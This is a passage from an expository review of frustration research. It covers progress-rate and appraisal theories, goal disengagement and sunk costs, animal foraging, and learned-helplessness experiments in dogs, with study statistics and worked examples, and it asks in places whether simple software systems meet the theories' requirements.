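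The theories also differ on whether slow progress is frustrating when a person expects it. A student who expects from experience to write one page a day, and does, has no prediction error, but she could still be frustrated if she needs to write two. A good test would vary expected and required speed independently.

*The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect* (Phan and Beck, 2020) reports another pair of experiments, which found a limit to the effect of speed. The participants, 147 in the first experiment and 179 in the second, were given two simulated work tasks that they were almost certain to complete. People who progressed faster on the current task expected to have more time for the next one. In the first experiment, this made them happier only if they expected to enjoy the next task, and in the second, only if they expected to earn money from it. The theory could account for these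 results if the next task was the goal that mattered, but it would then need a way to determine in advance which goal a person is monitoring.

### Where the reference rate comes from

A reference rate might come from a deadline, an instruction, past performance or what other people manage. A theorist could therefore explain almost any feeling after the fact by choosing a suitable rate. The best way to prevent this is to measure the reference rate separately, as some researchers have done by asking people beforehand how much progress they expect or want to make.

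Carver and Scheier also proposed that the reference rate changes slowly with experience. One way to model this is to reuse the rule for learning about rewards:

v_ref ← v_ref + α(v − v_ref)

If the student's reference rate starts at 2 pages a day, α is 0.2, and she keeps writing 1 page a day, her shortfall shrinks from 1 page a day to about 0.33 after five updates. Her frustration fades as she gets used to being slow. Someone who keeps exceeding the standard gets used to that too, which would prevent steady success from making a person happier indefinitely.

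A deadline has the opposite effect. Suppose the student has 10 pages left and five days to write them, so she needs to write 2 a day. If she writes only 1 a day, the required rate rises to 2.25 after one day, then to 2.67, 3.5 and finally 6. Her shortfall grows from 1 page a day to 5 even though her speed never changes. A deadline can therefore make frustration build up over repeated failures.

However, the required rate can't be the only standard. In the example of the forms, both setbacks leave the worker equally far below the required rate at every later moment, so by that standard they should feel the same throughout. Beck and colleagues found that they did not. Their participants seem to have compared their speed at least partly with something more stable, such as the speed they were used to.

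### Does good progress make people slow down?

If being behind on a goal makes people try harder, being ahead should make them try less, which Carver called coasting. He built on a 1967 argument by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of cognitive science, about how a system with many goals decides which to pursue. A bad feeling about one goal raises its priority, and a good feeling frees effort for other goals. A student who is ahead on her thesis, for example, can spend the evening on her neglected tax return.

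Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, tested this in 24 people, half of whom had bipolar disorder in remission. Each participant chose three goals, such as spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day for 21 days, participants rated their effort and progress toward each goal, and the progress they expected by the next report, on scales from 0 to 4. The researchers subtracted expected progress from actual progress and looked at how effort changed afterwards.

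Effort then rose by about 0.25 points for each point by which progress fell short of expectations, and fell by about 0.34 for each point by which progress exceeded them. The drop was larger in people without a mood disorder (0.50) than in those with bipolar disorder (0.19). Fulford and colleagues suggest this difference could help explain how success sometimes leads to mania. The increase after slower-than-expected progress was not quite significant in people without a mood disorder (p = 0.07).

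These numbers are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. Someone who works unusually hard one morning will probably make more progress than she expected and then return to a more ordinary level of effort, whatever she feels. This would look like coasting, and an unusually lazy morning would produce the opposite pattern. Some participants may also have finished the day's work early and had nothing left to do. Because Fulford and colleagues asked about progress and not about feelings, their results can't show that feelings caused the changes in effort.

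*Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) examined feelings in a diary study and two experiments. When people were close to a goal, good feelings about their progress led them to reduce their effort and turn to another goal. But good and bad feelings could have opposite effects on effort depending on how close the goal was. Feeling good therefore seems to lead people to coast near the end of a task, but not in general.

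*Building momentum* presents a recent model of persistence in which a goal's momentum is the progress a person has already made multiplied by the current rate of reward, and greater momentum makes people stay with the goal. Under this model, someone who is far along and moving fast should be harder to divert to another goal, whereas the coasting hypothesis implies that this is when people can most easily turn elsewhere. Both could be true if people who are ahead relax without giving up the goal, so an experiment would need to measure effort and commitment separately.

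The theory also predicts that frustration increases effort, but in Beck and colleagues' second experiment, more frustrated participants were less committed to the goal and performed worse. Carver and Scheier could answer that these people had begun to lose hope of the reward. That answer would need evidence that frustration improves performance while people still think they can catch up.

### Would a simple controller be frustrated?

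A car's cruise control compares the car's speed with a set speed and opens the throttle when a hill slows the car. This is part of what Carver and Scheier describe, but cruise control has no destination, so it can't measure progress toward one. A navigation app is closer to their description because it has a destination, tracks the remaining distance and could compare the expected arrival time with its first estimate. If it searches for a faster route whenever the driver falls behind, it has two loops and a corrective output. Carver and Scheier identify affect with the error in the progress monitor, so on a literal reading the app has affect whenever the driver is late.

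One response is to accept this as a claim about function and deny that the app feels anything, which makes the theory easy to apply but explains little about frustration in particular. A better response is to focus on the role of priority. When people fall behind on one goal, they can shift effort away from others and abandon what they were doing. The app only changes its route. It has no competing goals, and an error about the journey doesn't affect how much effort it devotes to anything.

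For the full theory to apply, a system must represent a goal and repeatedly measure its distance from that goal to work out how fast the distance is changing. It also needs a standard for this speed, which may come from experience or a deadline but must be distinct from the goal. Finally, a shortfall in speed must change how hard the system works and which of its goals it pursues. To test whether a system monitors its progress, an experimenter could hold the distance to the goal constant and vary how quickly the system had reached that point. A system that responds only to distance would behave the same way each time.

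## How an obstacle is judged

Snow and a badly parked lorry can each delay a driver by ten minutes. A progress monitor would register the same shortfall, but most drivers would be angrier about the lorry. Appraisal theories explain this by proposing that emotions depend on how people evaluate, or appraise, events against their goals. People can also appraise the same event differently. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (Angkasirisan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic jam that angers someone who has to arrive on time but barely bothers someone who isn't in a hurry.

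### Six questions about an obstacle

Appraisal theorists disagree about the full list of evaluations, but six are especially relevant to frustration. The most basic is whether the event matters to any of the person's goals, since an event with nothing at stake should produce little emotion. The others are whether it helps or obstructs the goal, whether she expected it, whether she attributes it to herself, someone else or circumstances, how certain she is about what is happening and how it will turn out, and whether she can change the outcome. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* divides the last evaluation into control, which is whether any human action could change the outcome, and power, which is whether this particular person has the means to do so. For example, a storm is beyond human control, while a locked door is controllable,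 though only someone with a key has power over it.

Suppose a woman is on her way to a job interview when a signal fault forces the railway to cancel her train. The interview matters to her, and the cancellation is an obstacle she didn't expect. Nobody is to blame, the train is certainly not coming, and a taxi might still get her there in time. She will probably be frustrated.

Her reaction could change if one of these answers were different. If she were travelling to a museum on a free day, little would be at stake and she might only shrug. If the interviewer had just phoned to ask for a later start, the cancellation would no longer obstruct anything. If the railway had announced it a week ago, she would be less surprised and perhaps more resigned. If the driver had not bothered to turn up, she would probably be angry, and if she had ignored a text message about the cancellation, she might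 feel regret. If the departure board showed only "delayed", she would be anxious because she wouldn't yet know whether she could get there. If there were no taxis and no second chance at the interview, she would be more likely to feel sad or resigned.

Disappointment depends more on the job than on the train. If she had been confident of getting the job, learning that she had lost it would disappoint her whatever the cause, even if she had no further use for a taxi.

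### Where the theories place frustration

In Ira Roseman's theory, frustration occurs when circumstances obstruct a goal and the person thinks that something can be done. The person feels anger instead if someone else is responsible, and sadness if nothing can be done. Richard Lazarus did not list frustration as a separate emotion, because all negative emotions involve an obstructed goal. In his theory, anger also requires someone to blame for an offence, and sadness also requires a loss that cannot be undone.

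Klaus Scherer's theory has no separate profile for frustration either. It associates anger with high control and power, and sadness with low control and power. Nico Frijda put more weight on what an emotion prepares a person to do. In his account, a gap between the current and desired states creates a readiness to act. This readiness is directed against the obstacle in anger and largely disappears in sadness.

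Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins sorted emotions by whether people are reacting to an event, an action or an object. Disappointment is displeasure that a hoped-for event did not happen. Anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of the person who caused it. Frustration is not one of their main types, and disappointment is the closest one. Their scheme leaves out whether the person can change the outcome, so it doesn't easily separate frustration from resignation.

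The theories therefore agree fairly well about anger, but not about whether frustration requires some hope of overcoming the obstacle. Keeling, Roesch and Clements-Croome drew on Roseman and Scherer in *Cognitive Appraisals Affect Both Embodiment of Thermal Sensation and Its Mapping* (2016), but predicted that people feel frustration, like resignation, when they have little control. They expected frustration to follow unexpected problems and resignation to follow expected ones.

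### What people report

Keeling and colleagues asked 166 office workers to recall a time when the temperature at work had given them strong feelings, and to choose the emotion that fitted best. Frustration was the most common choice, with 74 workers, followed by resignation with 30, dislike with 20 and anger with 8. Workers who held another person responsible were more likely to choose anger or dislike, as the theories predict. Expecting the problem had no clear effect on which emotion workers chose, but those who had expected it more said they had been more uncomfortable.

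*Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined results from 251 reports. The table gives some of its average correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with the number of studies in brackets. "n.s." marks a correlation that is not statistically significant, and a dash means no correlation was reported.

| Appraisal | Anger | Frustration | Sadness |
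|---|---|---|---|
| The event fits my goals | −0.31 (21) | −0.30 (5) | −0.31 (9) |
| Someone else is responsible | 0.37 (49) | 0.06 (1), n.s. | 0.11 (15) |
| The event is fair | −0.39 (31) | −0.53 (3) | −0.45 (1) |
| I have control | −0.12 (30) | −0.11 (4), n.s. | −0.27 (15) |
| I can deal with the problem | −0.24 (23) | −0.45 (1) | −0.08 (11), n.s. |
| I expected the event | 0.00 (5), n.s. | – | 0.14 (4), n.s. |
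| Something is lost for good | 0.27 (5) | – | 0.42 (6) |

Obstruction has almost the same correlation with all three emotions, which supports Lazarus's view that obstruction is common to them. Blaming someone else is much more closely related to anger than to sadness, while irretrievable loss is more closely related to sadness. The correlations in the frustration column are much less certain because so few studies measured frustration. Nearly every figure for disappointment comes from a single study.

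The evidence about power supports the theories less well. People who feel able to deal with a problem are less angry, but they should be angrier if anger involves a sense of power. Perhaps angry people feel powerful only in comparison with sad people. The correlations with control fit this explanation, but the correlations with ability to deal with the problem do not. In *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, people rated their ability to deal with the problem at 2.45 on average for episodes of anger and 2.22 for episodes of sadness, and the difference was not reliable. Their ratings of someone else's responsibility differed far more, at 5.82 for anger and 3.55 for sadness.

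Frustration also decreases as people feel more able to deal with the problem. This seems to contradict Roseman, but a correlation only measures a straight-line relationship. If people are calm when an obstacle is easy to remove, frustrated when it is difficult and resigned when it is hopeless, frustration would rise and then fall as obstacles got harder. Carver proposed the same pattern for effort. To detect it in frustration, a study would need to include hopeless obstacles as well as difficult ones.

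The lack of a link between anger and expectedness does not necessarily contradict theories based on violated expectations, because these questionnaires usually measure whether people expected the event, not whether they expected the reward. An office worker may know that the heating fails every Monday and still count on a warm office as normal. She would then predict the failure accurately but still judge it against the standard of a warm office.

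### Partial wins

People's descriptions of their appraisals may differ from the judgements they make in the moment. Chen, Eben and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Winning or Losing?*, tried to measure appraisals without asking about them. They relied on Frijda's idea that a larger gap between the current and desired states makes people act more vigorously, so a faster response should indicate a worse outcome.

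Participants paid points for an online scratch card and turned over three pictures. Three matching pictures returned five times the stake. Two returned half of it, so a partial win was a net loss. With no match, they lost the whole stake. In the first experiment, 98 people took an average of 699 milliseconds to press a key after a win, 563 after a partial win and 473 after a full loss. They were also slower after losing 5 points on a partial win than after losing 2 on a full loss, so they do not seem to have worked out how much they had lost.

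The third experiment, with 250 people, separated the amount of money from the rank of the outcome. Winning 20 pence on a 10-pence stake was the best result in one type of game and the second best in another. People responded about 60 milliseconds faster when it was second best. The size of the stake had no detectable effect on the speed of this first key press, but it did affect how soon people started the next game. Chen and colleagues conclude that the initial appraisal is "myopic", meaning that it uses whatever information is in view, and that other information may have an effect later.

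The paper acknowledges that response speed is an indirect measure. People may slow down after wins, as Staddon argued animals do after food, rather than speed up after losses. But a general pause after receiving money wouldn't explain why the same 20 pence on the same stake had different effects depending on its rank among the possible results. People's appraisal must have included at least a comparison with the other results.

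### One obstacle, different reactions

In *Negative emotionality and behavioral inhibition are associated with subjective frustration* (Yazdi, Celorio-Mancera and Lundström, 2026), 145 people did the same irritating task. They thought they were testing a navigation app. They had to type addresses on a tablet with the keys in alphabetical order and a 30-second limit, while the keyboard malfunctioned and the app gave late, unclear or negative feedback. Their pay depended on their performance. Afterwards they rated their frustration from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.40, with a standard deviation of 1.42.

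Frustration was higher in people prone to negative emotions and in those more sensitive to threat. Each additional point on a four-point scale of threat sensitivity was associated with about 0.79 more points of frustration. Neither sensitivity to reward nor a general belief in one's control over events was significantly associated with frustration.

This differs from Carver's 2004 experiment, in which people more sensitive to reward reported more frustration after losing one. The tasks may explain why, since time limits and warnings could make an obstacle threatening as well as frustrating. Yazdi and colleagues also gave out the personality questionnaires after the task, so frustrated participants may have described themselves more negatively. An appraisal theorist would expect people to differ in this way, but the study didn't measure how participants judged the obstacle, and some may have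 reacted more strongly to the same judgement.

### Do appraisals cause emotions?

Most of the correlations come from people who reported their appraisals and emotions at the same time, so it is uncertain which influenced the other. Someone who is already angry may look for a person to blame, and Berkowitz argued that unpleasant feelings come before such attributions.

Researchers can change the situation and see whether the emotion follows. In *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior*, Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had students predict where an object would appear next on a circle, and paid them for accuracy. After four normal rounds, the program carried out one group's predictions less and less accurately. Among 84 students in Germany and 125 in China, loss of control led to anger, which led to riskier choices. But the interference probably also cost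 the students money, and losing an expected reward might have made them angry whatever they thought had caused the loss.

A better experiment keeps the loss constant and changes only the explanation for it. Dill and Anderson's origami experiment came close to this. Participants gave harsher ratings after a selfish excuse, which suggests that judgements of cause affect how people react.

Some theorists regard appraisals as part of an emotion, but an appraisal can still cause the other parts. Chen and colleagues describe a view in which an appraisal changes the body, facial expression and readiness to act, and these changes together may produce the feeling.

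Another objection is that questionnaires may reveal more about the meanings of words than about emotions. If "anger" means being upset with someone at fault, people who say they were angry will naturally say that someone was at fault. Questions that themselves mention emotions make this worse. In Yeo and Ong's list, one measure of perceived obstacles is how frustrating people found the situation, and one measure of control includes the statement "I feel helpless." The correlation of 0.48 between obstacles and anger, the highest they report for anger, may therefore partly reflect a link between two emotion words. Measures such as response speed and facial movement avoid this problem, but they are harder to interpret.

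Babies can look angry when a reward stops, and rats speed up after finding an empty box, but probably neither has considered who is responsible. This is a more basic problem for appraisal theories. Appraisal theorists reply that an appraisal need not be conscious, deliberate or expressed in words. Frijda thought that appraisals usually happen quickly and automatically. The scratch-card results fit this, since people seemed to react to the pictures before they considered the stake.

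The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every response to an obstacle counted as an appraisal, the theory would explain nothing. An appraisal should at least depend on the goal, so that the same event affects an animal less when it doesn't want the reward. Azrin's pigeons meet this condition, because they attacked less when they were full.

### A minimal and a rich version

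A minimal version of appraisal theory requires only that a system have a current goal and detect that an event obstructs it. A rat whose expectation of food drops when a door closes in front of it may meet this requirement. Detecting the obstruction and reacting aversively may be enough for basic frustration. Disappointment also requires that the system expected a good outcome, but not that it judge who or what prevented that outcome.

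The rich version adds an attribution of cause and an estimate of power, which usually has to be learned from experience. Anger at someone requires the attribution, as do regret and guilt, in which people see themselves as the cause. Resignation requires the estimate of power because it depends on judging that nothing can be done. Sadness also requires this estimate, at least in Roseman's and Scherer's theories. If Roseman is right, frustration would need the rich version as well, because it would require a judgement that the obstacle can still be overcome. Under a broader definition, anger would not need the rich version, because people can become angry at a failure or a broken machine without blaming anyone.

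An experimenter could find out which version applies to a system by blocking the same goal in the same way several times and varying only the information the system gets about the obstacle, such as whether another agent caused it or whether there is a way around it. A system with only the minimal version would react the same way each time.

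## Giving up a goal

A woman who has missed her only chance at a job interview may realise that nothing can be done and still think about the job for weeks. In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger proposed a theory of how people and animals let go of a goal they can no longer reach. He called the goal an incentive and the process the incentive-disengagement cycle. Disengagement means withdrawing both effort and commitment.

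### Commitment as a lasting state

According to Klinger, committing to a goal creates a "current concern", a state that lasts until the person reaches or abandons the goal. *Dispatching the wandering mind?* explains that this state is latent but makes the person sensitive to anything connected with the goal. Klinger (2013), in *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams*, adds that people may notice, remember, dream about or act on such a cue, and that they need not notice it consciously. The woman might overhear the company's name in a café, for example, and lose track of her own conversation.

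Laboratory studies and daily life provide considerable evidence that people often think about their plans and unfinished goals. This supports the idea that people stay committed to a goal even when they are not working on it. It also separates commitment from expectation. The woman no longer expects to get the job, so her prediction error should be close to zero, but she is still committed to getting it.

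### Four phases

*You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022) describes the cycle as beginning with invigoration, in which an obstacle makes the person try harder and want the goal more. If the extra effort fails, she becomes angry and frustrated, in what Klinger called the aggression phase. If the goal still seems out of reach, anger gives way to sadness and resignation, the depression phase. In the last phase, recovery, she commits to new goals.

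Suppose a violinist fails an audition for an orchestra. She practises more and wants the place more than ever. After two more failures she is furious with the judges. Once she stops believing that practice will help, she becomes sad and rarely picks up the violin. Months later she starts teaching and enjoys it. Failure despite greater effort moves her from trying harder to anger, and the loss of any expectation of success moves her from anger to sadness. It is less clear what moves her from sadness to recovery, because saying that her old commitment has dissolved only describes the recovery.

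When Klinger proposed the cycle, animal experiments already supported its first two phases. Rats ran faster after finding an empty goal box, and pigeons attacked their neighbours when food stopped. But these results came from different species and procedures, so they could not show that one animal passes through the phases in order. The pigeons also did most of their attacking soon after their last food, which leaves little time for a separate phase of harder work.

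There is still little evidence for the order. Kappes and Schattke report that researchers have rarely studied how disengagement unfolds, and that it may sometimes be sudden and sometimes long and wavering. Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory predicts a sudden change. According to the theory, people put in as much effort as a task demands, provided that success is possible and the goal is important enough to justify the effort. If a goal justifies 8 units of effort, a person should put in 3 on a task that needs 3 and 7 on a task that needs 7, but nothing on a task that needs 9. Many experiments support this pattern, though some conflict with it. The experiments have not followed people as a task becomes harder than expected, so they don't show whether people become angry and sad before they stop trying.

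The depression phase is the most disputed. *Is depression an adaptation?* (2000) suggests that pessimism and a lack of motivation can be useful when further effort would probably bring danger, loss or waste. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse credits Klinger with showing the value of giving up unreachable goals. On his web page *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he also argues that people who cannot give up such a goal may progress from ordinary low mood to clinical depression, though he doesn't think all depression begins this way.

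If low mood helps people let go, it should predict disengagement. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined the available studies and found no reliable relationship between unpleasant feelings and disengagement (r = −0.10). This counts against the depression phase, but not strongly, because low mood could promote letting go while failure to let go worsens mood. Those two effects would push the correlation in opposite directions and could cancel out. Riddell and colleagues suggest replacing fixed sequences such as Klinger's with a tipping point, at which several influences together become strong enough to make a person change course.

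### Stopping without letting go

In the 2000s Carsten Wrosch and colleagues treated disengaging from a goal and re-engaging with another as separate processes, which Klinger had joined in a single cycle. To disengage, a person must stop trying to reach the goal and give up her commitment to it. To re-engage, she must find another goal, commit to it and start working toward it. Disengaging should spare her further failure and free her time and energy, and re-engaging should give her a renewed sense of purpose.

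People can stop working toward a goal and still be committed to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people had "frozen" goals, which they could not pursue but still cared about. Kappes and Schattke describe a survey by Hubley and Scholer in which people with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, depression and anxiety. The pandemic could have caused both the frozen goals and the distress, for instance through job loss.

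An experiment by Mayer and Freund gives better evidence that the two can separate. Participants had two goals competing for their time and had to stop working on one of them, either temporarily or permanently. Both groups then felt less conflict and valued that goal less, but the drop in value was larger in the permanent group. The temporary stop led some people to start giving up the goal but not others. Those who resumed when given the chance had devalued it only slightly, while those who declined had devalued it about as much as the permanent group.

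In Jochen Brandtstädter's theory, a person can give up a goal by changing it. Someone who wants to run ten kilometres but can manage only five can train harder, which he called assimilation, or change what she wants, which he called accommodation. She might decide that five is enough, care less about running or take up swimming. Either approach closes the gap between her situation and her goal. Accommodation need not be deliberate, so she may notice one day that she no longer minds.

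*Individual differences in goal adjustment* (Kappes and Greve, 2024) compared these theories in a survey of 433 people. Accommodation was the strongest predictor of well-being. When the analysis included all the measures together, a tendency to disengage went with worse well-being on most measures. One explanation is that letting go helps mainly when people also rethink their situation or find something else to pursue, and otherwise leaves them with less purpose. But everyone answered the questions only once, so unhappy people may have been quicker to give up.

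### Torn between going on and stopping

A person may go through a period between full commitment to a goal and letting it go when she repeatedly asks herself whether to continue. Veronika Brandstätter and colleagues call this an action crisis. It usually follows repeated setbacks, and it differs from an ordinary setback because the person now doubts the goal itself.

Their explanation builds on a theory that people weigh how desirable and feasible a goal is before choosing it. Afterwards they concentrate on carrying it out and tend to ignore reasons against it. This bias keeps people from dropping a goal over passing doubts, but it would also make a hopeless goal hard to abandon. An action crisis makes the person weigh the goal again while still pursuing it, so she alternates between planning the next step and wondering whether to take it.

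Among 58 students followed through a semester, those with stronger action crises at the start were less satisfied with their lives at the end, even after accounting for their initial satisfaction. Low satisfaction at the start did not predict a later crisis. This suggests that the crisis contributes to lower satisfaction, though something else, such as a course that was going badly, could have caused both. Over time, people in an action crisis often come to see the goal as less desirable, and those who do tend to feel better. Riddell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between action crises and disengagement, but from only seven samples. The theory doesn't specify what makes a person move from doubting a goal to giving it up.

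### Do people who adjust their goals feel better?

Riddell and colleagues' meta-analysis, published in November 2025, covers 1,421 effects from 281 samples in 235 studies. It distinguishes disengagement, re-engagement and flexibility (a general willingness to adjust one's goals). The table gives the average correlations, with "n.s." for those not statistically significant. Ill-being includes depression, anxiety and stress.

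| | Well-being | Ill-being | Progress toward goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.025, n.s. | −0.118 | −0.128 |
| Re-engagement | 0.255 | −0.206 | 0.100, n.s. |
| Flexibility | 0.326 | −0.266 | 0.156 |

The first two rows fit Wrosch's theory. People who disengage more readily are slightly less distressed but no happier, while people who take up new goals are both less distressed and happier. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people also found that well-being correlated more strongly with re-engagement (0.19) than with disengagement (0.08). The link between disengagement and well-being is tiny in both analyses; a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in well-being between people.

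The large correlations for flexibility are limited evidence about giving up a goal. Most of them come from a questionnaire designed to measure accommodation, and Kappes and Greve point out that it does not measure disengagement from a goal. Someone could score highly by finding the good side of a setback without abandoning anything.

These averages don't show that adjusting goals makes people feel better. Optimists are more likely to re-engage (r = 0.41), and they may be happier for other reasons. A good mood may also make a new goal look more attractive. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. In those studies, disengagement still correlated with ill-being at −0.12, and re-engagement with well-being at 0.29. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect people's mood on the day they answered, but following people over time doesn't rule out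 a common cause. Riddell and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies, and they rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

Most of the results for disengagement and re-engagement come from a questionnaire about how people usually respond when they have to give up a goal. This is a further limitation, because a person who reports letting go easily may not have given up a goal recently.

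### Why people persist too long

A simple rule for deciding when to stop considers only the future. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of the goal, c the cost still to come and A the value of the best alternative. It makes sense to continue if

pV − c > A

If V is 100, c is 20 and A is 10, a person should continue as long as p is above 0.3. The rule does not include what she has already spent, which economists call a sunk cost.

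People take past investment into account when deciding whether to give up a goal. Hubley (2024), in *Struggling to Let Go*, reports five studies with a total of 1,217 participants. People were less likely to disengage from personal goals in which they had invested more. This could be because people invest more in goals they care about, so Hubley also manipulated how much people thought they had invested, once in an unattainable laboratory task and once in a goal of their own. People led to think they had invested more responded less to signs that the goal was out of reach. In the last study, earlier investment also predicted stronger commitment a month later.

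This can be rational, because work already done can reduce the work that remains. If the remaining work falls from 20 to 5, the person should continue as long as p is above 0.15. A drop in p from 0.5 to 0.2 should therefore make her stop when the remaining work is 20, but not when it is 5. Some insensitivity to bad news may therefore be reasonable for someone who is nearly finished. It isn't reasonable when the person knows success is impossible, because past work then can't make the next step worthwhile.

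People also find it harder to let go of goals they chose for their own reasons. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* describes an experiment in which participants pursued a goal they could not reach. Those with more personal motives reported less disengagement. But among the 54 people who realised by the halfway point that the goal was unattainable, motives did not differ significantly between those who kept trying, those who stopped and those who switched to something else. Personal motives may therefore affect how attached people feel more than what they do.

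People also persist for reasons other than the goal itself. They dislike being seen as quitters, they find it harder to give up a goal when they have nothing else to pursue, and they may think an obstacle is temporary. A history of unreliable rewards would make giving up even harder if people learn as Amsel's rats did, because they would have learned to treat failure as a cue to keep going.

### Does frustration help an animal leave?

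In his incentive-disengagement hypothesis, Mauricio Papini proposes that the aversive reaction to a loss evolved to break an animal's attachment to a place that no longer provides food. Green and colleagues add that mammals have large brains and are very active, so they need a steady supply of energy and can't stay long where there is no food.

An animal could also leave without an aversive reaction, by lowering its estimate of what the site is worth. Suppose a site that used to give 12 pellets now gives 2, and another site always gives 4. If the animal moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward each new reward, it needs eight visits before the first site looks worse than the second. Now suppose the animal also subtracts its latest disappointment, the difference between the reward it expected and the one it got, from its estimate. After one poor visit the estimate is 10 and the disappointment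 is 12 − 2 = 10, so the site's net attraction is zero and the animal leaves at once. These numbers are invented, but they show how an aversive reaction could make an animal leave sooner. However, the animal will also sometimes abandon a good site after one unlucky visit.

Rats explore more after a reward shrinks, but the best evidence for the hypothesis is the lever experiment, in which they turned away from the lever whose reward had fallen. Even this experiment doesn't show that the aversive reaction caused the switch. Disrupting the hippocampus prevents the switch but not contrast in drinking, so the reaction to a loss may not be enough to make an animal leave. However, this comparison is between two different tasks.

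The hypothesis has other gaps. Ants also abandon a drop of sugar solution that is weaker than they have come to expect, so having a large brain that needs a lot of energy can't be the only reason to evolve such behaviour. People explore more when rewards become unpredictable, but Green and colleagues know of no study that tests whether frustration contributes to this. They also note that people with addictions who fail to get a drug often look for it in riskier ways. These people seem to feel frustration, and those who tolerate it poorly tend to relapse more, so strong frustration doesn't always lead someone to give up a goal.

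Frustration also makes animals try harder. A three-stage account that Green and colleagues describe reconciles this with giving up by placing the two at different stages. The animal first responds more vigorously, then searches for other ways to cope, and finally either stops altogether or switches to another goal. Stopping altogether resembles the passivity that can follow uncontrollable events. Unlike Klinger's cycle, this sequence doesn't require a phase of anger or sadness.

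### What giving up requires

A system can give up a goal only if it was committed to it, and that commitment has to persist through interruptions. Something must keep the goal ready to guide behaviour again when an opportunity appears. *GOALIATH* notes that psychologists have good evidence that commitment predicts performance but lack a mechanistic account of how it works, so the requirement has to concern the effects of commitment. A reminder of the goal should draw the system back to it after a pause, but not after real disengagement.

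Staying committed must also burden the system, for example by using energy, causing distress or keeping it from doing other things. Otherwise it would have no reason to give up even a hopeless goal. It then needs a rule for giving up that responds to evidence about the goal, such as its chance of success, its value and the burden still to come. The rule can be a poor one, as when people persist because of what they have already invested. Finally, the system needs alternative goals to which it can redirect the effort it frees by giving one up.

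An agent may stop after 50 actions because ordinary software counts its steps and ends the run. The counter has no commitment to the task that it could withdraw. The developer may pay for every action, but that expense doesn't affect the counter, and the forty-ninth failure adds one to the count just as the first did. The limit doesn't depend on evidence about whether the agent will succeed, so the software would end a run that was one action from success as well as a hopeless one. When the run ends, the agent doesn't turn to another goal.

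## Learned helplessness and the detection of control

Giving up a hopeless goal can save an animal effort, but animals sometimes give up when they could succeed. In one experiment, dogs first received electric shocks they could not stop. When the experimenters moved them to a box where they could end the shocks by jumping a barrier, most of them endured the shocks instead. Psychologists call this effect learned helplessness. Its discoverers first thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Decades later, they concluded that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals must learn that they can control it.

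### Three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. They strapped each dog in the first group into a hammock and gave it 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. The dog could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received shocks in the same hammock, but pressing the panel did nothing. The researchers "yoked" these dogs to the first group by making each shock last as long as the first group's average for that shock. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

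A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began in the floor and continued until the dog jumped to the other side or the trial ran out. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks by pressing a panel failed to escape on an average of 2.63 trials, compared with 2.25 for dogs with no earlier shocks and 7.25 for the yoked dogs. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed at least nine times, as did one of the unshocked dogs and none of the dogs that had controlled the shocks.

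The yoked group let the experiment separate the effect of being shocked from the effect of having no control. The yoked dogs and the dogs with control received the same amount of shock in the same place, so the amount can't explain the difference between the groups. One weakness is that Seligman and Maier excluded two dogs that didn't learn to press the panel, which might have left better learners in the group with control. But one of the excluded dogs later escaped from the box normally, and the other was too ill to test.

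In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box did not become passive after inescapable shocks in the hammock. They also pressed the useless panels more than dogs with no previous experience of shock. Dogs that had received similar shocks in the box but could not control them did become passive, so familiarity with shock did not protect the others. Seligman and Maier called this protection "immunization".

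### What it means to have control

The original theory was that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. To state this precisely, let O be an outcome, such as the end of a shock, and R a response. Controllability is the difference

ΔP = P(O | R) − P(O | not R)

The first term is the probability of the outcome when the animal responds, and the second is its probability when the animal doesn't.

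Suppose a shock stops within five seconds on 16 of the 20 occasions when a rat turns a wheel, and on 4 of the 20 when it doesn't. Then ΔP is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and turning the wheel gives the rat considerable control. If the shock also stops on 16 of the 20 occasions when the rat doesn't turn the wheel, ΔP is zero. Relief still follows turning 80% of the time, so a learner that registers only what follows its own actions would keep turning the wheel. If the probabilities are 0.2 when the rat turns the wheel and 0.8 when it doesn't, ΔP is −0.6, and the rat can control the shock by not turning the wheel. An outcome is uncontrollable only if ΔP is zero for every available action.

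Detecting control therefore requires information about what happens when the animal does *not* act. A rat that turned the wheel during every shock would have nothing to compare its successes with. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that this put the theory at odds with 1960s behaviourism, which held that animals learn only from the pairing of a response with its outcome.

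In the original theory, a dog that expects no control over shock has less reason to try to escape and more difficulty learning from a successful escape. Some yoked dogs jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but went back to enduring it on later trials. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, relieved the passivity by repeatedly compelling dogs to make the response that ended the shock. This fits the theory, since it exposed the dogs to a connection between the response and the end of the shock that they had not discovered or had failed to learn.

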